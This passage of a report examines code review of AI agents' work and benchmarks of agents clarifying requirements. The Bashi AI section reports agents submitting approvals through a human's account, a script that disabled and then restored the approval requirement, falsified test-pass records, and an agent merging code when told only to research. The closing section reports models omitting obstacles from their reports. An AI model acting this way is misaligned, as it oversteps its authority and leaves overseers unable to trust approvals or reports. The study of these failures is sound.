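The 18 minutes for Codex are also hard to interpret. Maintainers may have approved its changes with little review, or the changes may have been easy to assess. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that people may give Codex simpler, better-defined tasks. A developer may also have reviewed the code before opening the pull request, in which case the 18 minutes would not include that review.

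Automated reviewers seem to shorten the wait for a decision in some projects. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects as each project went from purely human review to using AI agents as reviewers. The time to a decision, measured in days per thousand changed lines, fell from 8.5 to 6.0 in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 in those that adopted agents rapidly. It hardly changed in a third group, which had relied heavily on simpler language-model reviewers before agents arrived.

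Dividing by size makes these gains look larger if changes have grown. A 100-line change that waits one day counts as 10 days per thousand lines, while a 1,000-line change with the same wait counts as 1. Zhong and colleagues found that, in the two groups that improved, agents tended to be involved in reviewing larger changes. But in those groups, reviews that an agent started were less likely to last more than two days, regardless of size, so part of the gain is probably real.

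The study also reports that quality did not improve, but it measured quality by warning signs in the review process and did not count missed defects. The sign that increased most was having the same reviewer on at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that has one AI reviewer check everything will show this sign automatically, even if the reviewer is excellent.

More worryingly, after an agent reviewed a change and posted a summary, a person typically replied with one short comment. In one case, the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project then merged the change.

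### Measurements from companies and a controlled trial

Evidence from inside companies comes largely from vendors. The 91% rise in review time that InfoQ reported comes from Faros AI's 2025 analysis of its customers' data, though many articles credit it to LinearB. In that analysis, teams that used AI heavily also merged 98% more pull requests. Faros and LinearB both sell tools for measuring and managing software teams, so they benefit when companies worry about bottlenecks. The teams that adopted AI most eagerly may also have already differed from the others.

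METR produced another result that articles often credit to LinearB. In a trial published in July 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The trial timed whole tasks, including the developers' own checking of the AI's output, but not colleagues' review of the finished code.

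In a February 2026 update based on newer tools, METR estimated that developers returning from its first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though neither difference was statistically significant. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some stayed out of the study, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted AI's help.

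The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current agents, but the developers' misjudgement of their own speed is still relevant. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that AI had quadrupled their output. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate such gains.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

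In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had tightened code review after a series of outages on its shopping site. Junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The report drew on an internal email and a briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes.

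Amazon disputes this account. It says only one of the outages involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. A second Fortune (2026) article reports that the Financial Times had seen two versions of the briefing, and that someone had removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

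It is therefore unclear whether the rule ever took effect. Amazon does confirm a narrower measure, which made peer review mandatory for access to production systems after a separate incident involving its cloud business and its AI coding tool Kiro.

Amazon also says the cause of the wiki incident was "unrelated to AI", because its systems allowed one engineer's mistake to spread too far. That seems to understate the tool's role, since it gave the engineer the wrong advice. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the domain knowledge was false. A reviewer who compared the engineer's action with the wiki would have found nothing wrong.

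A senior engineer is more likely to know that a wiki page is out of date, which is the best argument for a rule like the one the Financial Times described. But such a rule would take up a lot of senior engineers' time. If one senior engineer approved the work of five colleagues who each made five changes a day, the approvals would take more than four hours a day at 10 minutes per change.

### Who gave the approval?

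A sign-off rule also depends on the person named on an approval actually having given it. Bashi AI, which makes credit-analysis software, needed to show this for a security audit. Its rule required every change to the main branch to pass the tests and be approved from an account other than the author's.

Excluding routine bot updates, all 263 merges to that branch between 3 and 16 October 2026 met the rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that a coding agent had submitted from Manji's account. GitHub listed all of these approvals as Manji's, but he had decided on some himself and left others to agents, without recording which.

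The agents could also get around the rule. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. During an emergency on 1 October, another script falsely recorded four merges as having passed the tests. In August, an agent told only to research and report had merged two pull requests. Manji's team later wrote 45 corrections for its agents, but 35 were only instructions, with nothing to enforce them.

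Manji's results come from one company with three engineers, but they cast doubt on the public data. If agents elsewhere submit reviews through people's accounts, researchers will count them as human reviews. This could explain some of the apparent recovery in human review between mid-2025 and early 2026, although nobody has measured how much.

Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from a list of people, and letting only people change that rule. His team had not yet tried these measures. The measures would show who approved a change, but not how carefully that person reviewed it.

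### What automated review leaves for people

Companies differ on how much authority to give an automated reviewer. Manji notes that Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every pull request but cannot approve them. Since September 2026, GitHub has let approvals from its Copilot reviewer count towards the number a project requires.

Manji asked his two engineers what they still did themselves. One lets agents read the code line by line, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings and decides whether to approve. This engineer said the effort was moving from reading code towards making decisions. Both said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code under review. One ran a new test five times and it failed three times, although the automated run had passed. The other tried extreme input values.

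Two employees' answers to their manager's questions are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the report's other cases. Automated review can spare people much of the reading, but they then have to trust that it caught what mattered, and checking its findings won't reveal what it missed.

The risk is greater when the author and the reviewer are similar. In Li and colleagues' data, Copilot's reviewer wrote 91% of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests. As with StrongDM's agents, the coding agent and the reviewer may miss the same errors.

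Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 articles and online discussions to find out how practitioners explain such problems. A common complaint is that reviewers can't ask the author of agent-written code what it was meant to do, and must infer this from the code. Practitioners also say that polished code makes them less suspicious. Some fear a vicious circle in which hurried reviewers learn less about the software and so become worse at reviewing it. The researchers present these opinions as hypotheses to test. The first complaint suggests that a clear specification would save reviewers time, since they could compare the code with a stated purpose.

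Many practitioners would reserve human approval for risky changes and let routine ones through after automatic checks. This would shorten the review queue, provided someone can tell in advance which changes are risky. The unreliable test at Bashi AI had passed its automatic run, and the advice at Amazon came from the company's own wiki, so a sorting rule could easily have classed both as routine.

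## Clarifying a client's request before building the software

An agent could reduce how much reviewers have to guess about its code's purpose by asking the client what she wants before writing any code. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this on 100 projects adapted from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace that employs several of the researchers. Each original job paid at least $4,000. Upwork clients usually leave important details out of their first request, and freelancers learn them by talking to the client.

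### From a freelance job to a test

To prepare the projects, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read each client's original request and the recorded conversation with the freelancer, then listed the requirements that mattered for delivery. The client had stated some of these requirements, and others followed from the context. Two people with industry experience checked that the requirements, questions and tests for each project were consistent.

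The agent starts with the incomplete request and a folder of files. It then goes through these stages:

1. The agent reads the files and questions a simulated client, a model that has the complete requirements. It can ask as many questions as it likes.
2. A supervisor, also a model, checks each of the client's replies before the agent sees it.
3. When the agent decides that it knows enough, the conversation ends for good.
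4. One copy of the agent builds the software alone. The project counts as a success only if the software passes every acceptance test.
5. Another copy, which has the same conversation to work from, builds nothing and answers questions about the requirements.

Suppose the software should treat only approved cancellations as qualifying for a refund. The second copy might be asked which cancellations qualify, while the tests check what the first copy's program does with approved and unapproved ones. The researchers don't show the first copy the question, because it might then realise that approval matters. There are 512 such questions, about five per project, and each concerns a requirement that has its own tests. A model grades the answers and gives half credit for incomplete ones.

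| Model | Projects passed | Score on requirement questions | Individual requirements passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | 84.4% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | 85.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | 82.7% |
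| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

The order at the top is uncertain. With 100 projects, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 58% to 76% for Astra and from 53% to 72% for Claude Opus 5. Astra also helped write the tests and the reference solutions, which may have given it an advantage.

The strict scoring explains why the first column is much lower than the last. If Astra had an independent 88.5% chance of meeting each of five requirements, it would complete about 54% of the projects (0.885⁵). It completed 67%, so its failures must cluster in certain projects.

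### How much the missing information cost

Li and colleagues ran two of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, under three conditions. The agent either had no contact with the client, asked questions as usual, or received the complete requirements at the start.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No contact with the client | 6% | 5% |
| Questions before building | 49% | 39% |
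| Complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

For Luna, the differences are

missing information: 75 − 6 = 69 points

recovered by asking: 49 − 6 = 43 points

still missing after asking: 75 − 49 = 26 points

failures with everything stated: 100 − 75 = 25 points

Luna's questions therefore recovered 62% of the points lost to missing information. Flash recovered 34 of 66 points, or 52%. The sample is small, so these figures are approximate. The 95% interval is 33 to 53 for the 43 points Luna recovered, and 14 to 37 for the 26 points it did not.

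Luna still failed 51 projects after asking questions. By this arithmetic, an incomplete specification caused about half of those failures and faulty implementation caused the other half, though some projects probably had both problems.

The 69 points may exaggerate how much a real client would lose. The same tests have to run on every agent's software, so the requirements include details such as how to start the program and what form its output takes. An agent with no contact might calculate a total correctly but fail a test because it labeled the result "sum" instead of "total", which a client reading it on a screen might not mind. Without any contact, Luna scored 41% on the requirement questions and Flash 35%, so they understood considerably more than their pass rates of 6% and 5% suggest.

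### Where requirements got lost

The agents could ask any number of questions but stopped early. On average, they had obtained complete information on only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the original request, depending on the model. Their software still met at least 78% of all requirements, so they must have pieced together much of the rest from partial answers and the files.

Misunderstanding the client's replies was a smaller problem. When the client had fully explained a requirement, agents later described it wrongly in 2.8% to 6.4% of cases and incompletely in 2.4% (Astra) to 14.9% (Luna).

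Agents also explained 6% to 8% of all requirements correctly but then built them wrongly, depending on the model. In one project, Luna correctly said that malformed historical data should cause an error, while a valid but empty history should give an empty result. But its program began by converting whatever it received into a list, so an empty dictionary, which was invalid input, became a valid empty list and caused no error.

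Mistakes of this kind make up a larger share of the failures in stronger models. Astra's software failed the tests for about 11% of requirements, and Astra had explained roughly two-thirds of those correctly. Luna's software failed the tests for 18%, and Luna had explained only a third of those correctly. So for the best model, understanding the client may already be less of an obstacle than writing the code. The comparison probably overstates this somewhat, because each question names its topic. A question about malformed data reminds the copy of the agent answering it to think about malformed data, but the copy writing the program gets no such reminder.

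The complete-requirements condition also gave the agent organised requirements instead of the scattered answers it received in conversation. Some of the 26 points that Luna failed to recover may therefore come from losing track of what the client had said. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *ICAE-Bench*. They wrote detailed descriptions of 480 open-source projects, cut them down to short, vague requests, and let agents ask a simulated user up to 16 questions before or during the work. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38% of the tests, and no model passed every test for more than 13 projects.

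On 50 of the smaller projects, Peng and colleagues also gave agents the vague request together with every answer the simulated user could have provided. Four of the six models still did worse than with the original description, so asking the right questions would not have fully made up for the vague request in their case.

The form of the information made an even larger difference in another experiment on the same 50 projects. The model GLM-5.1 could always request example inputs and outputs. When the researchers put the same examples in its workspace as ready-to-run test files, the share of tests it passed rose from 37% to 62%. This result supports giving an agent some of the specification as tests.

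Asking more questions did not always help. GLM-5.1 passed 23% of the tests with a limit of 8 questions, 37% with 16 and 34% with 24, although it uncovered the most requirements with 24. The drop from 37% to 34% could be chance, but nothing in the experiment suggests that an agent should ask as many questions as it can.

### Questions before or during the work

Li and colleagues have the agent finish asking questions before it starts building because real clients may not be available throughout a long project. The original Upwork conversations give this design some support. On average, 69% of the requirements that clients revealed after the initial request came up in the first quarter of the time between the first and last messages, so freelancers might have learned most of what they needed from an early conversation. But the timestamps don't show when freelancers started coding, and almost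 a third of these requirements came later.

The same two models did much worse when Li and colleagues let them keep asking questions while they worked. Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and Flash's from 39% to 13%. Their answers about the requirements also became less accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused current requirements with earlier assumptions they had since had to abandon. Another possibility is that the agents started coding too soon because they knew they could ask later.

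*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal et al., 2026) found a similar drop when information arrived gradually. It compared two ways of instructing agents on 75 tasks from existing benchmarks. In one, the agent received everything at the start. In the other, a simulated user made a vague request, looked through the agent's work, and gradually revealed further requirements. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 51% of the tasks with full instructions and 27% with the simulated user. GPT-5.5 fell from 48% to 25%.

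The researchers had a model label the reasons for 287 failures. About a third of the labels were for technical bugs, and another third were for requirements that the agent had heard but never carried out. In about 12%, the simulated user had never mentioned the requirement, so the failure was not the agent's fault.

These results are compatible with Swartout and Balzer's argument that people learn what they want by building, because the simulated users already knew what they wanted and had nothing to learn from an early version. But learning by building means that each new requirement has to fit with everything already in the conversation and the code, and the experiments show that agents have not overcome this difficulty. Starting again from an updated specification, as Swartout and Balzer recommended, might avoid some of it.

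### A client who knows every answer

The simulated client in *SWE-Clar* is unusually well informed. When a real client had changed her mind during the job, the researchers kept only the requirements she finally confirmed, so the simulated client has her final decisions from the beginning. These may include needs she discovered only after seeing part of the software. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* points out that real users change their minds during a task and have expectations they don't voice. The simulated client also never runs out of time or patience, and *SWE-Clar* counts the cost of the agent's work but not the client's time.

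The simulated client made mistakes even though it had access to the full requirements. The supervisor sent back 561 of 4,418 draft replies, and about 300 of those, or 7% of all drafts, were factually wrong. Most were correct after revision. Nobody checks a real client's answers before the freelancer reads them.

In another respect, the client is less helpful than a person might be. Its instructions forbid it to hand over the whole specification, so if an agent asks for everything, the client must ask it to choose a topic first. A real client might volunteer extra information or send a document that answers many questions at once. The simulation could therefore make agents look better or worse at clarifying requests than they would be with people.

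*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people and 31 models play the customer in the same 165 customer service tasks. The agent succeeded 64% of the time with people and up to 78% with models. Simulated customers tended to be too cooperative, giving order numbers and other details at once where a person might only say that she needed help with a return. *SWE-Clar* instructs its client to avoid this fault, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to coding.

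Results also depend on which model plays the client. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the same customer-service agent and changed only the model playing the customer, which moved the success rate from 67% to 76%. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 23% of the tasks when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user and 31% when GPT-5.5 did. Li and colleagues used only Luna as the client, so nobody knows how much their pass rates would change with another model.

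Seshadri and colleagues also compared simulated customers with people in the United States. On tasks where the agent had failed all five attempts with a simulated customer, it succeeded 31% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five attempts, it succeeded only 39% of the time with people. Some of this difference would appear even with a perfect simulation, because five attempts are too few to measure a task's difficulty well. An agent can fail all five through bad luck on a task it would sometimes complete.

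There is less evidence about users of coding agents. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) had simulated users write replies at the same points as the real users in 89 recorded coding sessions. A model then scored how similar the simulated replies were to the real ones. A version of the user from *SWE-INTERACT* averaged 33 out of 100, and the paper's own simulated user scored highest, at 49. In 53% of replays of whole sessions with new agents, the *SWE-INTERACT* user asked for something earlier than the real user had. Agents tested with such a user may therefore get information sooner than they would in practice.

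Existing checks may not reveal these faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as approving broken work or favouring a particular agent, and tested four published methods for evaluating simulated users. No method detected more than six faults, and all four missed the favouritism. Some combined scores were even higher for users instructed to accept broken work.

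*SWE-Clar* avoids the problem of broken work because it uses tests, not the client's judgment, to determine whether a project succeeds. Favouritism is harder to rule out because Luna plays the client, the supervisor and the judge of the requirement answers, and is also one of the two agents in the three-condition comparison. As the client, Luna might give fuller replies to questions phrased like its own. But Flash, from a different company, shows much the same pattern, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the main result.

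### Which projects and which models?

The researchers began with 122 Upwork jobs and kept the 100 they could run locally and check with automatic tests. They left out design work that was hard to judge objectively. A client who wants an attractive website may be unable to answer detailed questions about it in advance. The benchmark is therefore most informative about software whose correct behaviour someone can write down, such as billing rules or data processing.

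The three-condition comparison also covers only weaker models. Luna tied for seventh of the nine and Flash came last, and each costs about 10 cents per project, compared with more than $5 for Astra. A stronger model might lose less when information is missing, because it can guess more of what the client wants. *SWE-Together* (2026), which replays 109 tasks from recorded coding sessions, found that stronger agents generally needed fewer interventions from the simulated user. But a stronger model might also make better use of complete requirements, which would leave the gap just as wide. Astra failed 33 projects after questioning the client, but it was not run with the complete requirements, so it is unknown how many of those failures better information would have prevented.

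## When an agent should ask, assume or stop

Questions cost the agents in *SWE-Clar* nothing, but a real client pays for every question with her attention and for every wrong guess with rework. When an agent finds a gap in a request that it can't fill by reading the files, it has four reasonable options:

- ask the user and wait for an answer;
- pick the likeliest reading, carry on and tell the user what it assumed;
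- build more than one version and let the user choose;
- stop and explain what is missing.

Agents often do something else, which is to guess and say nothing.

### The cost of a wrong guess

A simple rule for choosing between a question and a guess is to ask when

p × C > q

Here p is the chance that the guess is wrong, C is the loss from a wrong guess, and q is the loss from interrupting the user. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta et al., 2026) describes an agent that builds a quarterly report by calendar quarter when the user meant fiscal quarters. Suppose redoing the report takes 60 minutes and answering a question takes the user 5.

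- If the guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, the expected cost of guessing is 0.30 × 60 = 18 minutes, so the agent should ask.
- If the chance is 5%, the expected cost is 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes, so the agent should guess.

The two options cost the same when p is 5/60, or about 8%.

Now suppose the agent is about to email the report to 2,000 investors. Nobody can unsend it, and the company might spend 100 hours (6,000 minutes) dealing with a mistake. A 5% chance of error then means an expected loss of 300 minutes. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance means an expected loss of 6 minutes, which is enough to justify asking first. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that they make up 0.8% of agent actions through its public API, so an agent could check before each one without interrupting people very often.

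Asking helps only if the user knows the answer. If she has a one-in-four chance of knowing which quarters the investors expect, the question saves 0.25 × 18 = 4.5 minutes on average, which is less time than it takes. This assumes that she otherwise admits she doesn't know. A confident wrong answer would be worse, because the agent would treat the matter as settled. When nobody available knows the answer and the action is irreversible, the agent should stop or do only the reversible part, such as saving the email as a draft.

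Stating an assumption lowers C. If the agent states in the report's first line that it used calendar quarters, the user may notice the mistake at once and lose 10 minutes instead of 60. With a 30% chance of error, guessing then wastes 3 minutes on average, so asking is no longer worthwhile. Building both versions also works well here because they differ in only one setting. It works badly when a request leaves five such choices open, because two options for each would make 32 versions.

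The rule is a basic case of value-of-information theory from the 1950s and 1960s. Its weak point in practice is p, which the agent has to estimate. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the agent to score each request from 0 to 1, where 0 means there is exactly one correct solution and 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference. If the score reaches a set threshold, the agent must ask. Under the rule, that threshold should be much lower for the email to investors than for a draft report.

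### Do agents notice that something is missing?

Early experiments suggested that agents rarely asked questions unless pushed. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took 500 real bug reports from a subset of SWE-bench that people had checked for clarity, and used GPT-4o to cut each one down to a short summary. Agents then tried to fix the bugs with the full report, only the summary, or the summary and a simulated user who had the full report. If the report did not contain an answer, the simulated user said so.

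In the third condition, the researchers required the agents to ask questions, because they hardly ever did otherwise. Asking raised the number of bugs fixed by up to 74% compared with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to making up for the lost detail, fixing 89% as many bugs as it did with full reports. Llama 3.1 fixed only 54% as many.

A second experiment made questions optional and randomly gave the agent either a full report or a summary. Under a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the summaries and asked unnecessary ones on 8% of the full reports. When the instructions called questions critical to success, those figures fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything, whatever the instructions, while Llama 3.1 asked questions on 93% of the full reports. All these models are now old. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because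 GPT-4o's summaries left out more than people's vague bug reports usually do.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) made the gaps harder to spot. They chose 300 tasks that models could mostly solve, half software changes and half database queries, and had experts introduce three to five gaps into each. Some gaps are missing values, such as how short a racing driver's pit stop must be to count as "quick". Others are ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. Many become apparent only during the work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written task.

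The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague supplies the missing information only if the question targets a specific gap. The table shows how often each model succeeded in at least one of three attempts, both when it had all the information and when it had to decide what to ask.

| Model | Database: all information | Database: must ask | Software: all information | Software: must ask |
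|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |

Much of the drop comes from all-or-nothing scoring, since an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If Claude had an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it would ask about all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would do so at least once 36% of the time, which is close to its actual 39%. An agent can therefore ask about most of what it needs and still fail most of its tasks.

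Trinh and colleagues also score the questions themselves, so that an agent gains little by asking about everything:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, which gives a score of 14.5%. No model in the table scored above 58% on either kind of task.

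Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the benchmark's public ranking, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with about 80%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77%. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38% in the same ranking, but its combined score in the original paper was only 24%. The testing may have changed, but that can't explain why the top two models score about twice as high as Opus 4.6 within the same ranking. The paper's conclusion that no leading model has the judgement to ask for help is out of date.

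In HiL-Bench, the right response to every gap is to ask, because the experts rejected any gap that an experienced engineer could fill with a common default, such as retrying a failed request three times. The benchmark therefore does not test whether an agent makes sensible assumptions. Ordinary requests are full of gaps that a common default could fill, and an agent that asked about all of them would be exhausting to work with.

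### How long an answer stays useful

Gulati and colleagues measured what happens when an answer arrives late. They took 84 tasks with missing information, prevented the agents from asking, and supplied the information at a fixed point in the work. They reasoned that an answer can save only the work that doesn't already depend on a wrong guess. If the answer is worth V at the start, and a share c of the actions so far depends on the guess, its value is at most

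V × (1 − c)

In the quarterly report example, an answer worth 18 minutes at the start is worth at most 9 once half of the agent's actions depend on the wrong quarters.

The next table shows the results for tasks in which the goal itself was unclear, again counting success in at least one of three attempts.

| When the agent learned the goal | Tool-use tasks | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 86% |
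| 30% | 50% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 46% |

In the tool-use tasks, which take at most about 20 actions, the answer had lost most of its value by 30% of the way through. Missing inputs, such as which data source to use, were less urgent. Agents succeeded 46% of the time when they learned the input early, 36% when they learned it halfway through, and 33% when they never did.

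According to the paper's abstract, an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but the coding results contradict this. Agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still did much better than those that never learned it, presumably because they could revise the code. However, they wasted about 10 actions, compared with fewer than one when the answer came early. Only 18 of the 84 tasks involved code, so the ups and downs in the last column are probably noise.

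When agents could choose when to ask, they tended to ask late. In 100 sessions of simulated office work per model, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23. Their first questions came, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. An agent would do better to confirm the goal within its first few actions and ask about details after it has looked at the files, since HiL-Bench shows that many gaps can't be seen before then.

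### Training agents to ask better questions

Agents also differ in how efficiently they ask, which matters because each extra exchange interrupts the user again. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave eleven agents 2,250 short programming requests and told them to clarify anything unclear. Each request lacked its goal, lacked a technical condition, or contained a vague term such as "clean up". GPT5-Coder obtained 95% of the missing conditions in an average of 1.5 exchanges, while Qwen2.5-Coder obtained 64% in an average of 2.4. GPT5-Coder tended to combine its questions in one message, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder might ask about the type of data, wait for the reply, and then ask about the sort order.

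In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote correct programs for 9% of the ambiguous requests and 89% of the clarified ones. The difference is so large because the researchers had removed information the programs needed, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary request needs a question. GPT-4o did worst on requests with vague terms, where 7% of its programs were correct, perhaps because a sentence with a vague word still looks complete.

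Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to write better questions about bug reports. They first showed it 3,000 examples and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training favours those that earn a higher reward. Each set of questions earned four rewards, all between 0 and 1:

1. **Not redundant:** the share of questions that the shortened report doesn't already answer.
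2. **Diverse:** the share that don't repeat one another or follow a template the model uses for every bug.
3. **Answerable:** the share whose answers appear in the original report, which stands in for what the user knows.
4. **Relevant:** an average that gives more weight to the kinds of information most closely associated with successful fixes. A question about the error itself counts about three times as much as one about the expected behaviour.

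The total reward is the average of the four scores. A set that scores below 0.5 on either of the first two gets no reward, which stops the model from getting easy reward by asking for facts it already has.

CLARITI then asked its questions about 250 shortened reports, a simulated user answered them, and a separate coding agent tried to fix the bugs.

| Source of the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
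|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None needed (original report) | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI succeeded on only three more bugs than GPT-5, so the two are effectively tied on success. Its main advantage is that it needed 41% fewer questions despite being a much smaller model. It asked about the error in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. For one report, CLARITI asked no questions, while GPT-5 asked only unanswerable ones.

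The reason the training worked is less clear. Without the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, and the researchers conclude that unanswerable questions clutter the agent's context and do active harm. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too small a change to explain a 12-point drop in success. Even after the full training, most of CLARITI's questions had no usable answer in the original report.

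Trinh and colleagues rewarded questions more directly. Their model gained 0.3 for each question that found a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final bonus for the share of gaps it had found. After training on 120 tasks of one kind, it asked better questions and solved more tasks of both kinds, so it had learned more than a list of things to ask about databases. Leaving the bonus aside, this reward makes a question worthwhile whenever it has more than a 25% chance of finding a gap, however much damage a wrong guess would do. To learn the cost rule, a model would need a reward that also reflects that damage.

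An agent can ask better questions without further training. *CONTRA* (2026) looks for questions whose answers would change what the program does and filters out the rest, much as TiCoder looks for tests that some draft programs pass and others fail. On a benchmark of ambiguous coding requests, *CONTRA* identified more of the necessary questions than Claude Code did with the same underlying model.

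### How often agents pause and people step in

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. In its February 2026 data from 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

When Claude stopped, 35% of the time it was to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 13% of the time it was to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It also stopped to ask for test results, passwords or permission. When people interrupted Claude, their most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Claude probably should have asked before some of those interruptions, although people may also have thought of something new while watching it work. Claude itself sorted the sessions into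 these categories, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, even though experienced users were twice as likely to let it act without their approval at each step. They seem to have moved from checking every action to watching for problems.

Coding agents make most decisions about how to carry out a task without asking the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, estimates that people make 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it, and that each prompt leads to about ten actions. Leaving decisions to Claude is sensible if they are about things like file names. But Claude also makes 30% of the decisions about what to do, including what counts as finished, and a wrong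 guess there is more likely to matter to the user.

### Too many questions and too few admissions

If an agent asks about everything to avoid guessing silently, people stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to run a command. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one such request with an obviously dangerous command. Testers caught it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for a feature that removes most of these requests, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Still, the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

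A tired user can approve a permission request without reading it, but a question about what she wants, such as "calendar or fiscal quarters?", requires her to choose. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they evidently read at least some of them. A plan shows the user many of the agent's assumptions at once, before the agent has built anything on them, so it is a better use of her attention than 50 separate prompts. Coding tools are already cutting back on interruptions. Cursor, which makes one, says that only about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode interrupt the user.

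The fewer questions an agent asks, the more the user depends on its final report. If an agent has to total the sales from twelve monthly files but finds only eleven, it can finish the job and mention the missing month. That one sentence tells the user what to fix. If the agent doesn't mention it, the user may present the wrong total to her board. In the cost rule, leaving out the problem raises C, because the error remains until somebody finds it by accident.

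OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two of the company's tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, so the models can evidently report obstacles when told to.

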